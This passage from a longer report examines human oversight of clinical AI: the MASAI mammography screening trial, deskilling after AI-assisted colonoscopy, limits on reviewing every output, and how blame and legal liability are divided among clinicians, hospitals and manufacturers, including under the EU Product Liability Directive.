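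The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used an AI score to decide which mammograms needed a second reader (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

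| AI score | Readers | What the software showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low risk) | One | Score only |
| 8–9 (intermediate risk) | One | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 (high risk) | Two | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |

The radiologists could see the score from the start, but had to switch on the marks at the end of their reading, a mild form of cognitive forcing. The software also labelled roughly the top 1% of examinations "extra-high risk", and radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

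Only 7.2% of the AI group scored 10. A small number of examinations received no score and went to ordinary double reading, so about 92% of the women had one initial reader instead of two.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results.

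| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The programme found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The finding on interval cancers is more modest. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its target. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls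 this a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That is the best single estimate, but the confidence interval also includes no reduction.

### What MASAI shows about oversight

The radiologists often overruled the software, recalling only 38.9% of the extra-high-risk cases despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. The software rated 3,800 women as high risk, but the whole AI group had only 1,110 recalls, so the radiologists cleared at least 2,690 of those women. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have sent 7.2% of women for further tests instead of 2.1%.

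This shows that the radiologists filtered out many false alarms, but not that they improved on the software overall. A hospital could also run the AI alone with a stricter threshold, which MASAI did not test. The trial also had no group in which a single reader worked without AI. It compared two complete ways of organising screening, which is what a screening programme needs to know, but it does not provide values for d or f.

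The design also relied on a kind of automation bias. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists less ready to recall women with low scores and more alert to possible cancer in women with high scores. They call this a "beneficial bias". The danger is an error of omission, in which the reader skims a low-risk mammogram and misses a cancer. Interval cancers are a good test of that danger because they reveal misses that nobody noticed at the time, which few experiments on automation bias can detect. The overall interval cancer rate was reassuring, but there could still have been more misses among women with low scores, offset by fewer among the rest.

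In other programmes, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. If the AI score passed a threshold, the case went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the radiologists' judgements independent of the AI, but does not reduce the number of initial readings. Hernström and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which AI with a single reader raised detection by 4–5% over double reading. They suggest that the larger gain in MASAI may come from different software, or from letting radiologists see the AI's information while they read.

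Detection rose by about 20% in the interim analysis and by 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and to trust it more. This would benefit patients as long as the software stays accurate, but greater trust could also make a later fault harder to notice.

It is also unclear how well the result would apply elsewhere. All but two of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening, and the trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine. A radiologist told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that US practices typically have a single reader, so they have no second reading to cut. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm). Hernström and colleagues counted readings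 rather than minutes, and the trial did not test using the reduction in readings to give each radiologist a longer list.

### Losing skill through use

A clinician has to be able to do a task herself to judge whether the software has done it properly. If regular use of AI weakens that ability, an effect usually called deskilling, her checks will get worse even if nothing else changes.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which the software raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

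In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when doctors who have used AI work without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction, covering 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors.

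The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. If the patients were similar, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more people per 1,000 than before.

Every centre in the study introduced the AI software, and random assignment decided only who got AI after that. The study is therefore not a randomised trial of deskilling, because it has no comparison group to show what would have happened without the software. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Workload is one alternative explanation. The study recorded 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived and 1,382 in the three months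 after, and busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without AI.

The drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. According to The Hospitalist, this surprised the researchers, who took it as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance would also produce this pattern, because a centre that has had an unusually good few months will tend to do worse in the next few. But this effect would not explain a fall in the average across all four centres.

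Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have paid less attention when the software was off, having got used to its help, rather than lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a polyp. If so, a refresher course would do little, because they would still know what to look for.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that there is still little evidence on whether long-term use of AI software makes doctors better or worse. It also mentions recent studies from ordinary practice whose results have raised doubts about how much the software helps.

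### What hospitals do about deskilling

Some hospitals have started to act without waiting for better evidence. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US health system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes hospitals adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Starting with trainees is sensible because a trainee who always works with AI may never acquire the skills that an experienced doctor risks losing. A before-and-after study could not detect this failure to learn.

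Not everyone thinks losing skills to AI would matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System recalls worrying that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications. Eric Poon of Duke Health is less comfortable, and asks which skills clinicians need to keep for when the AI is unavailable.

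The EDPS gives an example that supports Poon. In 2009, ice disrupted the airspeed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had too little training in handling this manually, and all 228 people on board died. Chehade's comparison also fits treatment better than oversight. A surgeon needs open surgery only when the newer technique fails, whereas a radiologist who checks AI must be able to read a scan every time. If she can't, the hospital no longer has a check on the software, even if the software is working.

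A hospital could measure unaided skill by switching the software off for a random share of cases, as the Polish centres in effect did, but those patients would go without the software's help. For scans, cognitive forcing would measure the same skill without withholding that help, and would give the radiologist regular practice.

### Who may overrule or stop the software

The MASAI trial is encouraging on whether staff feel free to overrule the software. Radiologists made the final decision on recalls, could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, and rejected most of the software's strongest warnings.

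A trial led by committed researchers may be a poor guide to an ordinary department. Neither MASAI nor the recruitment and lending experiments from section three measured whether clinicians are afraid to overrule software. A hospital could survey its staff anonymously about this and compare how often junior and senior doctors override similar outputs. If juniors rarely override the software, they may be afraid to, or they may trust it more, so the hospital would still have to talk to them.

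Suspending the system requires wider authority than overriding one result, and the person with that authority may be off duty when the night team notices a problem. One solution is to let the senior doctor on shift switch the software off until the morning, and leave the decision about switching it back on to someone else.

The authority to stop the AI also depends on staffing. If a screening programme using the MASAI procedure has to suspend the AI and return to double reading, the number of readings immediately rises by about 80%. A programme that had already cut its radiologist numbers to match the lower workload could not do the extra readings, so whoever could stop the AI would be under great pressure to keep it running.

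### Can people review every output?

In a panel discussion reported in Becker's Hospital Review (*As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*), some health-system leaders said that hospitals cannot keep a human in the loop for everything. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said that reviewing every output is neither feasible nor always necessary, since doctors increasingly trust AI and will not check every summary and citation. He considers a person essential at other points, such as when AI detects that a patient is getting worse and someone has to give fluids. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said that people are "terrible at vigilance" and that there aren't enough of them.

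Others consider the check essential. Jonathan Kron, chief executive of BloodGPT, which sells AI that interprets blood tests, told TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that clinicians must oversee AI because it can be persuasive even when it is wrong. He believes that letting it act without a clinician's approval increases risk. AESIA also prefers a human in the loop.

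Neither side's argument is complete. Doctors may well stop checking summaries, but that is a reason to doubt human review, not evidence that the software would be safe without it. If AI is persuasive when wrong, as Kron says, it will sometimes persuade the clinician who is supposed to catch its errors.

The two sides may also have different outputs in mind. A wrong citation in a summary is often harmless and a doctor can correct it later, but a missed bleed may kill the patient before anyone looks again.

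Clinicians must decide how to use their limited time for checking. The imaginary, perfectly calibrated tool from section six produces 1,000 outputs, of which 90 are wrong. It marks 100 outputs as doubtful, and these include 45 of the errors. A clinician with ten hours can spend 36 seconds on every output or six minutes on each doubtful one. Suppose that a quick check catches 40% of errors and a careful one 80%, and that either way she wrongly rejects 3% of the correct outputs she reviews.

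| | Quick look at all 1,000 | Careful look at the 100 doubtful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 90 | 90 |
| Errors she corrects | 36 | 36 |
| Errors she introduces | 27 | 2 |
| Errors after review | 81 | 56 |

She corrects the same number of errors either way, but selective review is better because it gives her fewer chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. This supports Pfeffer's position, although the result depends on the assumed rates and on reliable confidence scores. With selective review, however, 45 errors reach patients unreviewed, which many hospitals and patients would find hard to accept.

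MASAI is the best real test of selective review, but at least one reader still checked every woman's mammogram. The trial therefore supports spending more of the radiologists' time on high-risk cases. It did not test whether low-risk cases can go without a radiologist.

Capacity also runs out after the check, when patients need follow-up. At Jefferson Health in Philadelphia, staff built AI that searches the past year's MRI scans for signs of neurological disease, but the team is too small to handle what it finds. Suppose similar software flags 600 patients for a heart ultrasound and the clinic has 10 spare appointments a week. The last patient would wait more than a year. If one flag in five is right, 120 people with heart disease would be waiting among 480 without it.

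### Guidance for hospitals

In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It has seven elements:

- policies and governance structures
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- ongoing quality monitoring
- voluntary reporting of safety events
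- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

The two organisations issued it as voluntary guidance, not as a condition of accreditation. Several of its elements are relevant to oversight, especially training and monitoring, but the list does not include staffing or review time.

*The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) is a guide for European hospitals, with ten steps in four phases, from setting up governance to continuing compliance after launch. It divides the legal duties between a hospital's IT, legal, clinical and ethics departments, which should make it harder for each to assume that another is handling them. It also cites an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. The guide's August 2026 deadline is out of date.

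Stanford's own framework covers staffing more directly. Pfeffer told the panel that before launching an application to analyse heart ultrasounds, for example, Stanford works out how many more cardiologists it would need to handle the extra patients.

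## Who is responsible when the check fails

If software misses a bleed and the radiologist who checks its result misses it too, the radiologist is the obvious one to blame, because she signed the report. Some patients agree. In *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of research on patients' worries, one patient says that the doctor is always responsible for checking and that the AI is "just a tool". The review also found that many patients did not know whether the developer, the hospital or the clinician would be responsible, and that this made them uneasy about the technology.

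### The argument from the final say

The case for blaming the radiologist has three premises:

1. The clinician had the final say on the diagnosis.
2. Whoever has the final say could have prevented the error.
3. Whoever could have prevented the error is responsible for it.

If all three claims are true, the clinician is responsible. The first is true wherever the override works, and the third sounds like common sense, but the second is weak.

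Suppose a man has a head scan after a fall. The scan shows a bleed two centimetres across, but the software does not flag it. The radiologist has the complete scan, ten minutes to read it and the ability to override the software, but she signs a report saying "no bleed". She could have prevented the error by reading the scan properly, so the second premise is true in this case.

Suppose the bleed is too early for any radiologist to see on this scan. The radiologist reading it can still override the AI, and the emergency department would act on whatever she wrote. But she has no reason to write anything except "no bleed", so she cannot prevent the error even though she has the final say.

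Lack of time is a harder case. Suppose anyone who looked for three minutes would see the bleed, but someone else has given the radiologist one hour to read 60 scans. She could have spent three minutes on this scan but not on all 60, and she had no indication of which one needed it.

The argument relies on two senses of "could". Having the final say entitled the radiologist to change the result, but she is responsible for the error only if she was also realistically able to detect it. Sterz and colleagues similarly hold an overseer morally responsible only if the overseer has information and self-control as well as power.

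The third premise also makes more parties responsible than its proponents want. The manufacturer could perhaps have prevented the error by training the software on more small bleeds, and the hospital by putting a second radiologist on the rota. If everyone who could have prevented the error is responsible, the clinician shares responsibility with both.

If no one person answers for each patient, everyone involved may blame someone else. That is a good reason to make one doctor explain to the family what happened, but not to penalise her for a mistake she had no real chance of catching.

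### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. It can arise by accident or by intention.

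One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that the clogged pipe that led to the initial shutdown had caused trouble for weeks, and that managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

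Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that they were blamed while the people who had designed the control room and run the plant were not. A radiologist could likewise make a real mistake and still take blame that belongs to others.

Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. The cases also concern press coverage and official reports more than court judgments. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, apply a related idea to medicine by imagining a clinic that buys a decision support system which outperforms doctors. The clinic reduces its doctors to checking the outputs and, because checking is quick, gives them more patients. Most of the doctors would probably accept whatever the system suggested. After an injury, such a doctor could become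 a "liability sponge", partly shielding the manufacturer and the hospital that designed the workflow.

### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop" itself, arguing that it makes AI systems look safer than they are, much as greenwashing makes products look greener. In a real control loop, such as the remote operation of a robot, information flows to a person and instructions flow back to the machine. The paper argues that decision systems in use today lack this return path. The phrase therefore doesn't show what the reviewer can see, when she can step in or whether anything changes if she does.

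Companies may have legal reasons to add a nominal reviewer. Some rights under EU data protection law depend on a decision being based "solely on automated processing", so people may lose them once a human reviewer is involved. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that a human played a role in theirs.

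Wilson and colleagues quote an earlier article by Green on algorithms in government, which argues that human review lets organisations escape accountability. The argument is easy to extend to a hospital and its supplier, and Giorgetti and colleagues in effect do so. But all three arguments are conceptual, and Wilson and colleagues still want to study how reviewers behave in real workplaces.

Not every human check is humanwashing. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence of that effect. The radiologists in the MASAI trial clearly had an effect, since they cleared most of the women whom the software rated as high risk. A doctor who approves 200 AI summaries in an hour probably has very little effect.

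### What Parsons and Rodman want clinicians to keep

Reviewers easily become scapegoats, but Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue in a 2026 commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine that clinicians should still answer for decisions made with AI. UVA Research News summarises the commentary in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

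Parsons and Rodman base their argument on the difference between diagnosing a disease and deciding what to do about it. AI may become better than doctors at diagnosis. But choosing tests, treatment and follow-up means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and they think no single answer is correct for everyone. Suppose a woman of 88 has a small bleed in her head and takes a blood thinner to prevent a stroke. Stopping the drug lowers one risk and raises the other, and the choice depends partly on which outcome she fears more. Clinical trials often leave out patients like her. A doctor who departs from the guideline for her sake is responsible for that decision, and Parsons and Rodman think this responsibility must stay with clinicians however accurate AI becomes.

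Another argument for holding doctors accountable is that it improves their decisions. On this view, a doctor who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". This is plausible, but fear of blame can also make a doctor choose whatever is easiest to defend.

The argument is a good reason to keep a doctor in charge of treatment. It is a much weaker reason to have a doctor check every scan reading, because whether a scan shows a bleed does have a right answer, and a more accurate machine might be better at finding it.

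Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". The doctor in Giorgetti's imaginary clinic has a stake but no time to reason, so on this view she does not really own the decision. A hospital that tells its doctors to own their outcomes therefore also has to give them time to think.

### One missed bleed, three causes

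Separating technical from organisational measures helps to establish who should answer for a particular failure. Suppose a patient's head scan shows a small bleed, the software finds nothing, the radiologist signs a normal report and the patient dies. Investigators might find any of these causes:

| Why the check failed | Measure at fault | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| After a software update, the viewer leaves out the images that show the bleed, without warning | Technical: the display | Manufacturer |
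| The hospital allows one minute per head scan | Organisational: reading time | Hospital |
| The radiologist has every image, enough time and a working override, but signs without opening the scan | None: the necessary measures were in place | Clinician |

The patient's record would look the same in each case, with a wrong result above the radiologist's name. Anyone who holds the person with the final say responsible would also blame her each time. But disciplining her would not fix the viewer or the rota, and the next radiologist would have the same problem.

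The kind of measure is only a first clue to who is responsible, so investigators also have to ask who was carrying it out. A failure can also have more than one cause. If the hospital had ignored two complaints about missing images, it would share responsibility for the faulty viewer. The hospital may be responsible even in the third case, if most of the radiologist's colleagues also sign without looking because that is the only way to meet their targets.

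*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a written division of responsibility at a hospital in Shenzhen. The developers, who include the hospital's own AI centre, are liable for design flaws, insufficient training data and known errors they fail to correct. The hospital is responsible for deployment, staff training, audit logs and keeping to approved uses. Clinicians have "ultimate responsibility" for the final decision, and are liable if they skip the required verification or override a correct recommendation. If the AI and the clinician were both wrong, the hospital's administrators, the developer and independent experts review the case together. The hospital's ethics committee approved the scheme, and the patient consent process includes it.

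Dividing responsibility in writing beforehand is better than arguing about it after a patient has died, but this division gives clinicians a poor incentive. A clinician who follows the verification steps and accepts a wrong recommendation gets a shared review, whereas one who overrides a correct recommendation is liable for the harm. A clinician who is unsure can therefore best protect herself by agreeing with the software, which defeats the purpose of asking for her judgement. The hospital's listed duties also don't include giving clinicians time for the verification.

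### Negligence and the standard of care

When assigning blame, courts consider more than who had the final say. *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) distinguishes three legal routes: negligence by the clinician, the hospital's vicarious liability for people who act on its behalf, and the manufacturer's liability for a defective product.

A negligence claim depends on whether the clinician fell below the accepted standard of care and so caused the harm. Giorgetti and colleagues explain that courts generally rely on medical experts to judge this. An error alone does not prove negligence. If the bleed was invisible on the scan, the experts would probably conclude that any competent radiologist would have signed the same report. Even missing a visible bleed may not show unusual carelessness, since the clinicians in the knee-scan study left about a third of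 the AI's errors uncorrected. A court could still decide that a common error falls below the standard.

If the radiologist had one minute per scan, the patient might also have a claim against the hospital. Courts can divide liability among several parties, but Giorgetti and colleagues warn that the clinician may still bear a larger share than her part in the decision warrants.

AI also makes the standard of care less certain. Aiersilan notes that doctors may be liable both for relying on a wrong recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool that was available. In an example from BMJ Future Health (2026), an endocrinologist sees what she thinks is a harmless cyst on a thyroid ultrasound, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have unnecessary and harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has the extra work of reassuring the patient and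 documenting why she is not doing a biopsy, and she may be liable for the delay if the AI was right.

Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* covers a JAMA Health Forum brief on the same "no-win" position. According to the brief, the strain of answering for opaque tools could itself lead to burnout and medical errors.

Aiersilan mainly proposes treating the doctor and the AI as a single responsible unit. It is hard to see how this would help an injured patient, who can't sue a piece of software. He also suggests, more practically, that hospitals adopt protocols to protect clinicians who critically override a flawed recommendation. But a clinician who doubts a recommendation doesn't yet know whether it is flawed, so to make her willing to override it, the protection would also have to cover careful, well-documented overrides that turn out to be wrong.

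### The new Product Liability Directive

In a product liability claim, the patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces one from 1985. Member states must transpose it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so the old rules still cover software already in use by then.

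The recitals, or explanatory introduction, of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treat software as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A hospital can also be a manufacturer if it develops software for its own use. The recitals count products made for a publicly funded service as commercial, so a public hospital that built its own sepsis score would probably be liable for defects in the score.

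The patient must normally prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. This is difficult with complex software, so the Directive helps her in two ways.

Once a patient suing a manufacturer has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. For the faulty viewer, this could include records of how the manufacturer tested the update. Courts can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

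The other is a set of presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| Defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence |
| Defect | The patient shows that the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| Defect | The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect |
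| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the patient shows that what she has to prove is likely |

The presumption about safety requirements could connect this law to the AI Act. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, a patient might be able to rely on the presumption by showing that a system had no working override.

The Directive also rules out the common argument that a manufacturer owes the patient less because a clinician had the final say. The manufacturer's liability to the patient is not reduced when someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. The maker of the faulty viewer would owe full compensation even if a more careful radiologist would have noticed the missing images, though it could still try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

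The clinician's check could still matter when the court decides whether the product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court considers its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. A manufacturer might argue that software which misses 6 bleeds in 100 is safe enough because its instructions require a radiologist to read every scan. The patient could answer that radiologists will foreseeably skim scans the software hasn't flagged. Courts have not yet settled this under the new rules.

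These aids to proof don't extend to negligence claims. If the one-minute limit was the cause, the patient depends on national law to obtain the rota and prove her case. The AI Liability Directive would have adjusted civil procedure to address problems of proof in AI cases, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025, and Bauer notes that no successor is planned.

Evidence may also disappear before the patient sues. She has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the system's logs for only six months, so the log may be gone if a missed cancer is discovered two years later.

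### Whom the public blames

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two experiments that Choi, Kim and colleagues published in 2026. The experiments tested how people react to a hospital after an adverse event, meaning an injury caused by medical care rather than by the disease. People held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to say they would take legal action, when the event involved AI than when it involved only a doctor.

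The researchers also compared three ways of dividing the work. In autonomous collaboration, the AI did the main task and the doctor had a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration, the AI produced an output and the doctor then reviewed it or built on it. In interactive collaboration, the doctor made an independent assessment and incorporated the AI's input. Only the interactive form, in which the doctor was most involved, reduced blame of the hospital and the likelihood of complaints.

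Sequential collaboration, the ordinary human-in-the-loop check, did not protect the hospital from blame. This is some evidence against the claim that a nominal reviewer shields the hospital from public blame, though a court might see it differently. The finding concerns blame of the hospital, so the doctor could still be a crumple zone, taking blame for the system's failure.

The experiments measured attitudes, so they don't show that interactive collaboration reduces injuries to patients. Everett's trial found little difference in accuracy between doctors who answered before the AI and those who answered after it. The researchers who ran the experiments suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process, but a hospital could do that by rewriting its patient leaflets, without giving doctors more time to think.
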